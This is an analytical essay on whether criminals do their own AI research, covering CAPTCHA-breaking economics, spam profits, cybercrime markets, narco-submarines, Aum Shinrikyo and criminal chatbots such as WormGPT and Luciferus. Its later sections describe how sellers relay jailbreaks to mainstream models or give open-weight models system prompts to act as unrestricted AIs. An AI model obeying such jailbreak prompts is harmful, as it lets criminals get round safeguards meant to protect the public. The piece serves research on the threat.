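The best-known evidence that spammers wanted AI research comes from von Ahn and concerns the reCAPTCHA test. In *reCAPTCHA*, von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues built the test from words in scanned books that character-recognition software had failed to read. Visitors who typed in the words helped to digitise the books. A spammer who could pass the test by machine would presumably have better reading software than the people digitising the books.

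Techdirt's *Spammers Solving Difficult AI Problems With An Underground X Prize* (20 April 2009) reported that spammers had set up a kind of innovation prize of around $500,000 for software that could pass such tests. Techdirt found the story through Slashdot, whose post two days earlier cited an article in *New Scientist* as the source. The original passage, which the blog Futurismic quotes at more length, is more cautious than Techdirt's version. It says that von Ahn had "seen bounties as high as $500,000 offered", which it calls five times the top prize in the Loebner competition for a program that could truly pass the Turing test.

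So the figure is the top of a range, and its only source is the person who invented the test. We don't know from these accounts who made the offers, whether they had the money or whether anyone ever collected it. If the offers were genuine, they are good evidence of a motive. They also suggest that the people making them had no researchers able to do the work, since they were advertising for some.

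Von Ahn was relaxed about the prospect because spammers who wrote a program to read distorted text would have solved an AI problem, and websites could switch to another kind of test, such as one based on images. But the possibility of a switch also made the bounty a poor investment, because the buyer could not know how long the software would stay useful.

### Who broke the tests

Academics had begun breaking CAPTCHAs several years before those reports, with the inventors' encouragement. Manuel Blum and his student von Ahn published sample puzzles as a challenge to AI researchers. The news article *Up to the Challenge* quotes von Ahn as saying, "We want people to do good AI." Berkeley professor Jitendra Malik and his doctoral student Greg Mori took up the challenge. Their method, published in 2003, treated the letters as objects to recognise against a cluttered background, and it passed Yahoo's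 test more than 80% of the time. Von Ahn and colleagues called this significant progress in text recognition, and it is the clearest case of the theory working as intended, although it involved no criminals.

In 2008, Jeff Yan of Newcastle University revealed a program that solved the puzzles protecting Microsoft's e-mail services 60% of the time, according to The Kurzweil Library's *How Spam is Improving AI* (2008). Criminals were working on the same puzzles. Slashdot's *Fallout From the Fall of CAPTCHAs*, citing *Computerworld*, says that attackers cracked Yahoo's by January 2008 and Gmail's and Hotmail's later. By then, people with no cracking skills could get programs online that automated the attacks. Together with XRumer, the forum-spamming program, these attacks are the best evidence that criminals did some technical work of their own.

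It is hard to say how much reverse Turing tests drive criminals to do AI research, because outsiders could rarely tell whether software or hired workers were solving the puzzles. The blog Futurismic describes a malicious program that opened 500 accounts an hour at Yahoo and Hotmail. Its writer suspected that people were solving the puzzles, because 500 an hour seemed too slow for a machine. But that is about one account every seven seconds, close to the pace that Websense's analysts took as a sign of software in the later Hotmail attack.

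Google then overtook the spammers at the skill that had prompted Kelly's question. In 2014 the company, which by then owned reCAPTCHA, announced that software it had written to improve its maps by reading house numbers in Street View photographs could also solve the hardest distorted-text puzzles with 99.8% accuracy.

Websites then switched to picture tests, and researchers began working on solving those. Hossen, Tu and colleagues (2021), in *An Object Detection based Solver for Google's Image reCAPTCHA v2*, used software that finds objects in photographs, and concluded that Google's picture test was "essentially broken". The US National Science Foundation paid for part of that work. Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, solved every puzzle using YOLO, a widely available family of object-detection models.

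Von Ahn and colleagues had expected that breaking CAPTCHAs would advance AI. Mori and Malik did have to improve text recognition to beat one, but by this time their successors were using methods that other people had developed for other purposes. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern in the latest models, which can solve many existing puzzles without special training. A criminal who passes a test this way uses existing AI research without contributing to it.

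This list of breaks is one-sided because academics publish their results and criminals usually don't. A gang could have had a better solver than Yan's in 2008 and kept it secret. But the low price of the alternative makes it doubtful that a gang would have had a reason to build one.

### A million solutions for a thousand dollars

Garfinkel's 2003 estimate was two cents an account, but prices then fell a long way. By early 2009, according to MIT Technology Review's *The CAPTCHA Arms Race*, spammers had "simply enlisted networks of humans". For *Re: CAPTCHAs* (2010), Motoyama and colleagues bought solutions from commercial services, which passed each puzzle to a worker in a low-wage country and returned the answer. They found prices as low as $1 per thousand. A reader commenting on Slashdot's *Google ReCAPTCHA Cracked* mentions a service that charged $2.

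Suppose a spammer hired three engineers, at $100,000 a year each, to write a program that solves the tests, instead of paying people to solve them at $1 per thousand. Ignoring the cost of computers, one year of the engineers' work would cost as much as 300 million human solutions. A spammer who opened 500 accounts an hour, day and night, would need about 4.4 million solutions a year, so 300 million would last 68 years. The engineers might also fail, or the website might change its test soon after they finished.

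The case for research was better in 2003, when accounts cost two cents each and the engineers' salaries would have bought only 15 million of them. The comparison is rough because Garfinkel's price covered the whole process of opening an account. The reward for replacing labour with software shrank as labour got cheaper.

Developing a solver makes more financial sense for someone who sells solutions to many spammers. A service that handles a million puzzles a day takes in about $1,000 a day at the lowest price. If a program replaced all its workers, the service could recover a $500,000 bounty in 500 days at best, provided that websites didn't change the test in that time. This investment is unattractive but not absurd. A seller can spread the cost over many customers, which may be why the solving software that did appear on the criminal side was often for sale.

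Some defenders saw that they also had to make human labour more expensive. MIT Technology Review reported that Jon Bentley of Avaya Labs and Henry Baird of Lehigh University had proposed scattering many small tests through a website, so that getting around it would take too much of a hired worker's attention to be worth the money. A spammer who wanted to avoid that cost would have had more reason to invest in software.

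People whom spammers paid to solve reCAPTCHAs still helped to digitise old books. Von Ahn got the useful work reCAPTCHA was designed to produce, but AI did not advance.

### Current models and current tests

General-purpose models have now changed these prices again. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *COGNITION*, gave 18 kinds of puzzle to seven models from commercial and open-weight developers. The models reliably solved puzzles that mainly required recognising something, at about the cost and speed of a person. They did much worse when they had to mark an exact spot, count objects in a cluttered picture or click on things in the right order. Wang and colleagues also report that commercial solving services have begun to combine such models with human workers. Although these services had a strong incentive to develop their own solvers, they are using models that AI companies built.

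Several groups published further measurements in 2026. Liu and colleagues tested leading models on existing puzzles and on 27 new kinds they designed to defeat AI agents. *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (2026) compares general models with an open-weight model fine-tuned to solve CAPTCHAs. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) measures how much harder a test becomes when it also checks how the visitor solved it. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (Song, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on similar tests, reports results for newer models. In *Training AIs to Solve CAPTCHAs* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier reproduced the results of another project, by Salman and Bicakci.

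| Source | Puzzles | Best success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, February | An existing logic puzzle, "Bingo" | 80–90% |
| Liu and colleagues, February | 27 new kinds | 5.9% (people: 98.8%) |
| *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents*, March | Mixed existing kinds | 84.2% after fine-tuning |
| Song, Su and colleagues, June | Ten kinds, answer only | 90.0% |
| Song, Su and colleagues, June | Eight kinds, answer and behaviour | 45.0% |
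| Schneier, October | 16 kinds | 85.4% |
| Song, Peng and colleagues, October | Nine kinds, answer and behaviour | 80.0% |

The puzzles differ from row to row, so the table can't be used to rank the systems. It does show that software now gets through most ordinary puzzles often enough for a spammer. In June, adding checks on behaviour cut the pass rate of Claude Opus 4.6, the best model when only the answer counted, from 88.0% to 23.8% on the same eight kinds of puzzle. By October much of that protection had gone. GPT-5.5 passed 66.7% of the time with existing agent software and 80.0% with software that the researchers had written.

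The fine-tuning result is the most relevant to what criminals could do themselves. Fine-tuning raised an open-weight model's score from 39.3% to 84.2%, while GPT-5.4, a much more powerful general model, scored 56.8%. Criminals who did the same would be malicious developers in a modest sense, but they would add only one narrow skill to the model.

The 5.9% in the second row is low partly because Liu and colleagues kept only new puzzles that a fairly strong model had failed at least 70% of the time in a trial. They also tested models from early 2026, which newer ones have since overtaken. Wang and colleagues got a similar result by redesigning one kind of puzzle, which cut the best models' success rate from over 95% to zero. Defenders can evidently still find tasks that separate people from machines, at least for a while.

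Such puzzles don't push spammers towards research, though, because the better a test is at stopping machines, the more sense it makes to pay a person to solve it. Running GPT-5.2 on the new puzzles cost about $3,122, or at least $6 an attempt, and it nearly always failed. People solved them in 31 seconds on average. A hired worker would want more than a tenth of a cent for that, but far less than $6.

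CAPTCHA performance is also a poor guide to a model's capability. In *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (2026), Schneier quotes an account of a Claude model so powerful that Anthropic restricts access to it. Asked to pick out the shape that didn't match the others, the model went over the same images repeatedly until the puzzle expired. Capelouto's *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (2026) covers the same Anthropic report. The programs that spammers used to pass CAPTCHAs in 2008 could do almost nothing except read distorted letters.

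### Was Stross right about spam?

Stross's argument was about spam filters rather than CAPTCHAs, so it isn't refuted by the fact that people can be hired cheaply to solve CAPTCHAs. A spammer can pay someone a tenth of a cent to type six characters, but a convincing personal message takes much longer to write. If any reverse Turing test were to push spammers into AI research, it would more likely be a good spam filter than a CAPTCHA.

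Mark Liberman, replying on Language Log, gave an economic reason why spammers weren't doing AI research. Liberman suspected that spam rewarded "propagation rate much more strongly than payload quality", meaning that spammers gained more from sending more messages than from writing better ones. Liberman's blog was receiving spam comments in which a program had replaced words with rough synonyms, producing phrases such as "my kinfolk is frank". Liberman wrote that the program would have earned a C "out of pity" as undergraduate AI homework twenty years earlier.

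One reader noted that prey doesn't have to become cleverer to survive an arms race. Fish, for example, lay so many eggs that some offspring live anyway. Another reader, signing as Barry, observed that people were inventing all the new tricks on both sides. For the race to produce real machine intelligence, a program would have to invent them, and Barry thought AI researchers would probably build such a program before spammers did. There was some evidence the other way. A reader had recently gained a crowd of fake Twitter followers with quite plausible profiles, and only their posts showed that they were fake.

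Barry was right. The design behind today's language models came from Google researchers working on machine translation in 2017, and large AI companies turned it into products. The arms race over spam didn't drive that work, although Stross could claim that one side developed advanced AI, since Google also runs one of the world's largest spam filters.

Spammers have since adopted the results. In 2025 Alex Delamotte and Jim Walter of the security company SentinelOne documented a program called AkiraBot, which advertised dubious search-ranking services through the contact forms and chat boxes of small businesses' websites. It used a cheap OpenAI model to tailor a message to each business. Since September 2024 it had targeted more than 400,000 websites and got its messages through to at least 80,000. The operators also used commercial services to help them get past CAPTCHAs.

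AkiraBot's messages are almost exactly what Stross described in 2010. Liberman's economics also still applied, because the operators relied on enormous volume to sell a poor product. But good messages now cost less to produce, because a language model can tailor each one for a fraction of a cent.

So Stross correctly predicted what spam would become but was wrong about the cause. Liberman correctly explained why spammers weren't doing the research but didn't foresee that they would be able to rent the results. Spammers who rent can be cut off by the provider. When SentinelOne reported AkiraBot, OpenAI disabled the operators' access key, which it could do only because they were its customers.

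## What crime groups invent and what they buy

AkiraBot's operators rented nearly all the sophisticated parts of their program. This is normal in cybercrime, where specialists sell or rent out each part of a crime to other criminals. Researchers call this trade cybercrime-as-a-service. A group that has never done research is unlikely to begin with artificial intelligence. So what criminals have developed in other fields, and what it cost them, is some guide to whether they would ever build an AI.

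News reports are a poor guide to how inventive crime groups are because, as Collier and Clayton (2022) point out in *A “sophisticated attack”?*, nearly everyone involved in a cybercrime gains by calling it sophisticated. The attackers look competent, the victims look blameless, and the police have an excuse for not catching anyone. In 2020 a 17-year-old English schoolboy copied a gift-voucher website and took £6,000 in a week, and both the police and the judge called the fraud sophisticated. When hackers stole customers' details from the internet provider TalkTalk in 2015, the company blamed "very smart" criminals, who turned out to be teenagers using a method that had existed since before they were born.

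Collier and Clayton accept that some attacks deserve to be called sophisticated. Their examples are the SolarWinds break-in, which the US government blames on Russian intelligence, the Stuxnet program, and a method of breaking into mobile phones developed by NSO Group, an Israeli company that sells spyware to governments. No profit-seeking gang built any of them. Collier and Clayton call the number of people able to discover new kinds of attack "tiny".

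Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) reach a similar view in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, using a collection of more than 100 million posts and messages from criminal forums and chat channels. They argue that the criminal underground lacks the money, skills and equipment for frontier research, and that new techniques come from universities, security companies and governments. Criminals do innovate, however, in adapting other people's technology and organising a business around it. The collection covers forums that anyone can join, so it is better evidence about small operators than about closed groups, which might keep a discovery to themselves.

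### What a better spam message would have earned

Kelly and Stross had spammers in mind, and one study measured spammers' earnings unusually well. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) infiltrated Storm, a network of infected home computers that sent spam on its operators' orders. They ran eight of the machines that relayed those orders and altered some of the spam messages so that their links led to a harmless copy of the advertised pharmacy's website. They counted a sale whenever a visitor reached the purchase page.

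In 26 days the infected computers tried to send almost 350 million pharmacy advertisements through the researchers' machines. These led to 28 sales, or one for every 12.5 million messages, worth $2,731.88 in all. Kanich and colleagues estimated they had seen about 1.5% of the network, so the whole campaign would have brought in around $3.5 million a year if it never paused. The pharmacy business probably kept half, leaving the spammers about $1.75 million before costs.

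These numbers are uncertain because they rest on 28 people in one campaign, none of whom paid. Kanich and colleagues warn strongly against applying the rate elsewhere. The numbers are still far more reliable than the claim, circulating at the time, that Storm's spam made "millions and millions of dollars every day".

If a better message had doubled the rate of sales, the spammers would have gained another $1.75 million a year, enough to pay 17 engineers $100,000 each. So modest research into writing better spam could have paid for itself, at least for someone who owned a network as large as Storm.

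Research on the scale of a frontier model could not have paid for itself. To recover $200 million in one year, a single spam network would have needed a new message that sold about 115 times as well as the old one. It would have had to take some four million orders a year instead of about 35,000, even if running the model cost nothing and no rivals copied the message. A tenfold improvement, which would be astonishing, would take nearly 13 years to repay the money.

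A cleverer message also can't overcome some obstacles, because many e-mail providers reject messages based on the computer that sent them, whatever the text. Of roughly 41,000 infected machines that reported back on their deliveries, 81% appeared on a single blacklist of suspect addresses. The spammers could respond by infecting more computers, and Storm's own recruiting messages could add between 3,500 and 8,500 a day. This supports Liberman's guess that spam rewarded volume more than quality.

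Spammers without a network of their own had even less to invest, because the going price for sending a million messages was a little under $80, while a million of Storm's messages earned less than $8. Kanich and colleagues suspected that the network's owners were running the pharmacy campaign themselves for a commission on sales, not for a paying customer. They estimated that writing and maintaining the software took roughly two or three good programmers. Those programmers had to automate the rewording of each message to get past filters, so Stross's arms race did produce some technical work, but only enough for a very small software firm.

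### The hard part was finding a bank

Spammers also have to get paid. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues followed the whole business from the spam message to the delivery of the goods. They used nearly a billion web links from spam sent between August and October 2010 to work out who ran the shops, and they placed more than 100 orders and traced the payments.

By then most spammers were only advertisers. They earned a commission, typically 30–50%, from a sales programme that supplied the online shop and arranged payment and delivery. If a defender shut down a web address, a new one cost as little as a dollar, and replacement servers were just as easy to find. Banks were harder to replace. Three of them handled the payments for over 95% of the goods the spam advertised. A shop that lost its bank needed days or weeks to arrange another, and few banks would knowingly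 take this kind of business.

Slides by Paxson, who worked on both spam studies, quote someone apparently in the trade complaining that Visa "is burning us with napalm". A spammer whose software imitated human writing perfectly would have had the same trouble with Visa. Spending on artificial intelligence would have improved the messages, which already worked well enough, without fixing card payments, the weakest part of the business.

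### A start-up without investors

In *Silicon den*, Anderson, Clayton and colleagues generalise from cases like this by treating cybercrime as entrepreneurship. Their account has six stages, and ransomware, which they regard as a type of crime that grew into a serious problem, shows how they work:

1. **Preconditions** create the opportunity. Companies had come to depend on data held on connected computers, and cryptocurrency gave extortionists a way to collect money without a bank.
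2. **Barriers to entry** keep newcomers out. A gang needed software to lock the victim's files and a way into the victim's network, but specialists came to sell both.
3. **Pathways to scale** turn a trick into a business. Gangs moved from private individuals to companies, which could pay far more, and rented their software to other criminals for a share of the ransom.
4. **Bottlenecks** slow that growth. Somebody has to negotiate with each large victim and launder the proceeds, and both jobs take skilled people and time.
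5. **Weak defence** lets the crime continue. Many companies left known flaws unrepaired, and some governments, notably Russia's, rarely acted against gangs that attacked only foreigners.
6. **Saturation** sets a limit. Gangs compete for the same victims, more of the victims refuse to pay, and a very damaging attack brings governments after the culprits.

Research is not one of the stages. It could matter at the second stage if criminals could only get past a barrier by discovering something, but ransomware gangs didn't have to, because two academic cryptographers, Adam Young and Moti Yung, had described the basic method in 1996 as a warning. Collier and Clayton class later changes, such as targeting companies and stealing data from victims who kept backups, as changes in how criminals organise the crime.

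Some gangs are large enough to resemble firms. Lusthaus (2025) describes an industry with coders, managers and entrepreneurs, and gives DarkSide and REvil, the groups behind the 2021 attacks on Colonial Pipeline and the software company Kaseya, as examples of professional organisation. Internal messages leaked in 2022 showed that Conti, another ransomware group, had dozens of people on monthly salaries. But salaried staff aren't necessarily researchers. According to *Crime is boring*, much of the work in cybercrime is tedious maintenance, which criminals hand to badly paid contractors.

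Their finances make a long project even harder. A lawful AI company can raise billions of dollars years before it makes a profit. A gang can't sell shares or borrow from a bank, so it has to pay for anything new out of what it has already stolen. On the Cambridge security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, the *Silicon den* team compares this to running a technology start-up "with the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall".

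In his doctoral research, Rolf van Wegberg found that underground markets don't supply everything a would-be cybercriminal needs (summarised in TU Delft's *Cybercriminals don't simply buy their technology off the shelf*). A gang that can't buy a component has to build it, find a substitute or give up. Criminals have sometimes chosen to build, and those cases are the best test of the view that criminals do no research.

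### EncroChat

Drug traffickers who wanted to talk to each other without the police listening could buy modified phones from EncroChat. The phones could send encrypted messages and delete them automatically. The owner could wipe the whole device by entering a special code, and a helpdesk could wipe it remotely. According to Eurojust's *Dismantling encrypted criminal EncroChat communications leads to over 6 500 arrests* (2023), a phone cost about €1,000, and a six-month subscription with round-the-clock support cost €1,500.

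Investigators estimated that the company had more than 60,000 users. If all of them had subscribed for a full year, they would have paid €180 million, plus €60 million for the phones. Actual income was probably well below that, since not everyone subscribed at the same time and resellers presumably took a cut, but it was still far more than Storm's spammers could have hoped to earn. It is unclear how many people the company employed.

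Almost nothing in EncroChat's secure phones was scientifically new. Hughes and colleagues say that independent specialists, rather than established crime groups, develop services of this kind, generally by reworking existing systems. Buying makes sense for crime groups because a cartel that built its own secure phone would bear the whole cost, while EncroChat could spread it over tens of thousands of customers.

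The arrangement also gave the police a single target. French officers kept finding the phones during operations against organised crime and began investigating the company in 2017. They discovered that it used servers in France, and in 2020 investigators got past the encryption and collected over 115 million conversations. By June 2023 the case had led to 6,558 arrests, and the authorities had seized or frozen nearly €900 million.

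Criminals who buy secret technology also have trouble checking who made it. In 2021 the FBI revealed that it had been running Anom, an encrypted phone service with about 12,000 devices in use, and reading its users' messages.

### Smuggling submarines

Colombian traffickers came closer to running their own research programme. They wanted a vessel that could carry tons of cocaine past patrols, and no shipyard would sell them one. Small Wars Journal dates the first detected narco-submarine to 1993 and says that cartels hired Russian naval engineers to help design and build such vessels.

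The most ambitious attempt was a half-built submarine that Colombian police found in September 2000 in a workshop at Facatativá, near Bogotá, high in the Andes and more than 200 miles from the coast. The builders had planned to take it to the sea in pieces. H I Sutton, a naval analyst, gives its length as about 36 metres, its payload as 150 to 200 tons and its estimated cost as $10 million. The Day's *Submersibles Challenge Colombian Navy* (2008) gives its length as only 78 feet (24 metres). Both sources say that Russian engineers had helped.

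Traffickers then turned to semi-submersibles, boats that travel with most of the hull under water. According to StrategyPage's *Submarines* (2010), these were easier to build than the Russian designs, which proved too complex and expensive. Each semi-submersible cost less than $1 million. According to another Small Wars Journal article, the authorities seized a growing number of similarly designed vessels in 2005 and 2006, a sign that the builders were producing prototypes in quick succession.

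Builders returned to full submarines once they had more experience. In July 2010 Ecuador's police and armed forces, acting on American intelligence, seized a diesel-electric submarine about 30 metres long, which DEA (2010) described as fully operational. It could carry about ten tons and had yet to make a voyage, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *Drug-smuggling submarine is seized in Ecuador*. The jungle shipyard had living quarters for at least 50 people. Ten years later the Colombian navy raided a boatyard and found an electric submarine. Officials estimated that it cost $1.5 million, according to USNI News' *Rare Electric Narco Submarine Seized in Colombia* (2020).

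If cocaine sells for $20,000 a kilogram wholesale, a ten-ton cargo is worth $200 million, so a vessel that cost several million dollars would repay the traffickers many times over on its first successful trip. Navies had used diesel-electric submarines for a century, but the traffickers spent years secretly adapting the technology to cheap fibreglass, hiring foreign experts and learning from failures. We know mainly about the boats that the authorities found. Some of the others evidently got through, and those may have been the better designs.

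Criminals can develop a complicated machine when it removes the main obstacle to a very profitable trade. A language model would not have removed the main obstacle spammers faced, and it would do even less to remove the one cocaine traffickers face.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo went further than any trafficker in running its own laboratories. From about 1990 until 1995, the cult tried to make biological and chemical weapons. It had around 10,000 followers in Japan and more in Russia, including trained scientists, and estimates of its wealth run as high as $1 billion. Its status as a registered religious organisation also gave it some protection from official scrutiny.

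The biological programme failed. Members worked on botulinum toxin and anthrax and tried several times to use them, but caused no known deaths. The anthrax was a strain that veterinarians use in a vaccine.

The chemical programme did kill people, but it used sarin, a nerve agent that German chemists had discovered in 1938. Followers released it in the city of Matsumoto in 1994, killing eight people, and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing at least 13 and injuring thousands. The cult had built a factory, reportedly for about $30 million, to make sarin by the ton, but never got it working as planned. Police raided the cult's buildings two days after the subway attack, and in 2018 Japan executed the cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, and twelve followers.

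Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and colleagues interviewed imprisoned members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo for a 2011 Center for a New American Security study. They concluded that chemical weapons are probably easier than biological ones for such a group to acquire. Even so, Aum's chemical programme only produced poor-quality sarin, a nerve agent that states had known how to make for half a century.

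Aum, a private group, kept a secret weapons programme going for about five years, which shows that criminals can be patient. But its results were mostly bad, despite its wealth, graduates and fanatical motive. I'm not confident that a similar group would do as badly at AI, because much laboratory skill has to be learned through practice, whereas a programmer can download working code and a trained model. Developing a better model would still be much harder than downloading one.

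### Who could afford it

Most criminals could never pay the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to develop a frontier model, though a few could. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimates that ransomware victims paid about $1.25 billion in 2023, a record at the time, and a little over $800 million in 2024. That money was split among dozens of groups and their partners. Chainalysis also estimates that Conti, the biggest earner in 2021, took at least $180 million that year, so even the leading gang would have struggled to pay for a large training run.

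The scam compounds of Southeast Asia are much richer. These are guarded sites, mostly in Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar, where workers, many of them trafficked, run online romance and investment frauds. In 2024 the United States Institute of Peace estimated that syndicates in those three countries were stealing about $43.8 billion a year. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime, counting a different set of victims, put losses in East and Southeast Asia at $18–37 billion for 2023. Both figures are rough, partly because most victims never report a loss.

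In October 2025 American prosecutors charged Chen Zhi, the chairman of Cambodia's Prince Group, with running forced-labour scam compounds, and moved to confiscate about $15 billion in bitcoin. If the prosecutors are right about where the money came from, one criminal business had enough to pay for a frontier model many times over, though no evidence has emerged that it tried to train a model.

North Korea's hackers had a comparable income in 2025. Chainalysis estimates that they stole about $2 billion in cryptocurrency that year, including roughly $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in one theft that the FBI attributed to the country. Although they steal as criminal gangs do, they work for a government, which can train them for years, protect them from arrest and wait for results. An advanced AI that North Korea paid for with stolen money would therefore still be a state project. A reader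 commenting on Light Blue Touchpaper suspected that some other cybercriminals also get a kind of venture capital from states.

### The missing motive

Money is therefore the main obstacle for spammers and most ransomware gangs, but not for the richest syndicates. Skilled people are scarcer, although the submarine builders were able to hire them. Hughes and colleagues suggest that more could become available if AI puts many skilled programmers out of work and some of them turn to crime. Patience is unusual in a business that lives on its latest takings, but Aum and the traffickers both kept going for years.

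The rich groups seem to lack a motive more than anything else. Traffickers paid for submarines because they needed something like them to move their product. The scam compounds can make billions of dollars with telephones, scripts and forced labour, and they can rent a language model cheaply. An expensive research project would have to earn far more than those methods already do, and nobody has shown how it would. The spammers of 2008 had a better reason to want a machine that could pass as a person, but by a rough estimate, Storm's pharmacy campaign gave its owners only about $1.75 million a year, before costs, to spend on one.

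## What criminal AI consists of today

Anyone can rent a chatbot with a criminal brand name for a few dollars a month. Sellers have offered these services since 2023, and some claim to have built their own model that never refuses a request, which would make them AI developers. But lawful companies or research groups trained every model that outsiders have identified behind these services.

The chatbots get a lot of press coverage but are probably a small part of what criminals do with AI. Much of the rest happens on ordinary products such as ChatGPT and Claude, or inside groups that don't advertise. Nobody can see all of it. Academics read the forums, security companies study attacks and advertisements, police forces have evidence from their own cases, and AI companies can search their customers' accounts. Most of them also benefit from making the threat look large or their own response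 look effective.

### From WormGPT to Luciferus

In July 2023 the security company SlashNext described WormGPT, a chatbot advertised on a hacking forum for about €60 a month. It ran on GPT-J, an open-weight model that the research group EleutherAI had released two years earlier, and the seller claimed to have trained it further on data about malware. WormGPT was much weaker than the free version of ChatGPT. GPT-J has six billion parameters, while GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, has 175 billion.

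The service closed within weeks. Hughes and colleagues quote a message from people who said they had developed a much-reported criminal chatbot. The researchers don't name the chatbot, but the details match WormGPT. The developers complained about the press and called their product "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". They said anyone could do as well or better by using a well-known jailbreak (a prompt that bypasses a model's safeguards) on ChatGPT itself. The bad publicity gave them a reason to play down their product, but they also named GPT-J as their model, which agrees with SlashNext's account.

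Selling such a service takes no AI research. A seller can pass customers' messages to a mainstream model along with a jailbreak, then pass back the answers. Or the seller can download an open-weight model and add a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before every conversation. Fine-tuning, which unlike these two methods changes the model's weights, takes more skill and money. Customers see the same chat window in all these cases and can't easily check a seller's claim to have built a new model.

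Zilong Lin and colleagues studied this trade in 2023, when it was new, and published the results in *Malla* (2024). According to Hughes and colleagues, Lin's team examined 212 services and found that all of them relied on just eight underlying ones. The team had the services write malicious code, fraudulent e-mails and fake websites. The code included basic working attacks, and the team tested the e-mails and websites on people recruited online. Models and their safeguards have changed a great deal since, so the study is now mainly of historical interest, though it does show that many criminal products can come from very few models.

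The WormGPT name stayed in use after the original service ended because other sellers adopted it. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two newer chatbots called WormGPT. One ran on Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and the other on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral.

By 2025, the trade in criminal AI tools had begun to resemble any other software business. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes English- and Russian-language forums where sellers offered free versions with advertisements and charged more for extras such as image generation. Sellers advertised almost every notable tool as an aid to phishing. These sales claims are better evidence of what criminals want to buy than of what the tools can do.

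Several more services have attracted attention since:

- **DIG AI.** Underhill (2026), in *DIG AI*, describes it as an uncensored tool on the dark web, the part of the internet that people reach through anonymity software. Researchers identified it in 2025.
- **MessiahGPT.** Its price in August 2026 was eight dollars a month, according to Antipov (2026), in *ChatGPT для плохих парней*. The security company Trellix found its sellers promising help with ransomware, phishing and other malicious software, as reported by Ticong (2026), in *‘MessiahGPT’ AI Service Promises Ransomware, Phishing Kits, and Malware*.
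- **Kriminal.ai.** This one operates on the open web, where Google's search engine lists it, and has a public page with five price levels. Researchers at ThreatDown found that it was reselling jailbroken access to Grok, according to Todd, in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims*.
- **Luciferus.** A seller calling themselves "Optimus_Prime" advertised it on the forum Exploit in August 2026, at $35 to $75 a month.

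It is unclear which models DIG AI and MessiahGPT run on. MessiahGPT's sellers are unlikely to have built their own model, since at the price they charge, even a thousand subscribers would bring in only $96,000 a year.

The seller of Luciferus made the boldest claim, that it ran on a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters. Markovic (2026) reports in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* that analysts at the security company Sophos couldn't confirm this. They thought, with low confidence, that the service ran on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. They also warned that such claims can mislead, because training a genuinely new model takes a lot of expertise, data and computing power. The service does seem to answer criminal requests. When the analysts asked for a simple program to control someone else's computer,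 it supplied code, though they didn't run it.

The forum advertisement for Luciferus also offered a private model trained on the buyer's data, for a negotiable price. If anyone delivered such a model, it would be custom fine-tuning, a real step towards criminals developing AI themselves. The service's website didn't mention the offer, and it listed the ordinary subscriptions under different names and at lower prices.

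Markovic gives a commercial reason for sellers to prefer open-weight models. A jailbreak stops working once the model's developer blocks it, but a seller who runs a downloaded copy controls that copy and can keep selling it. Running a copy requires no research, but this advantage gives criminals a reason to learn to run and adapt models themselves.

Leaked source code provides the best look inside one of these products. Researchers from the Russian security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University in St Petersburg obtained the code of an unnamed service, according to Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026). The service was an open model from Mistral with a system prompt instructing it to play the part of an unrestricted AI. Its answers drew on public articles about computer security. The seller had advertised automatic scanning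 of other people's networks and viruses that kept changing their form, but neither feature existed.

More than 4,000 people had registered with this service, but only about 200 had paid. The researchers found resellers of ordinary models charging between $60 and $700 for access. If this seller's price was in that range and each of the 200 paid once, the seller took in between $12,000 and $140,000. DeepSeek spent roughly $12,000 on the fine-tuning that Bengio and colleagues describe, so a seller could perhaps afford to alter a model. But even $140,000 is less than 0.1 per cent of the cost of a frontier model.

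Apart from the services in Lin's study, outsiders have identified the model behind six of these eight services (tentatively, for Luciferus), and all six were selling other people's models under a new name. Most of these discoveries came from companies that sell protection against cybercrime. The finding is more believable because a criminal laboratory would have been a better advertisement for these companies than a relabelled chatbot. But they mostly investigate products offered for sale, so they could miss a model that a gang trained for its own use and had no reason to advertise.

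### What people on the forums do with AI

Hughes, Collier and Thomas first posted their study in March 2026. Their collection of over 100 million posts was too large to read, so they searched it for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (writing software by telling a model in plain language what it should do). They found 808,526 discussion threads and kept the 97,895 that began between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 10 December 2025.

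A program sorted these threads into 122 topics. The researchers selected 300 threads at random from different dates and forums to read closely, and another 300 from across the topics. They added 2,603 threads about AI-assisted coding that a language model had picked out. Two of the researchers read all 3,203 threads, and one then read more than 20,000 other discussions.

Choosing the threads in several ways was a good idea. The model picked longer, more detailed threads, and from those alone the researchers would have concluded that people on the forums mainly used AI to write code. The other samples showed that different uses were much more common. News stories about AI and crime probably have the same problem, because journalists also pick the most striking examples.

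People on the forums were very curious about criminal chatbots, but mostly asked for free access or speculated about the future. The researchers found no significant evidence that anyone had learned to hack from these services or built working tools with them. WormGPT never came up in more than 25 threads at a time. Talk of such products fell after early 2024, as people turned to jailbreaking mainstream models. By the end of that year they were complaining that jailbreaks were hard to find and soon stopped working. Some tried open-weight models on their own computers, but these were slower and generally much worse.

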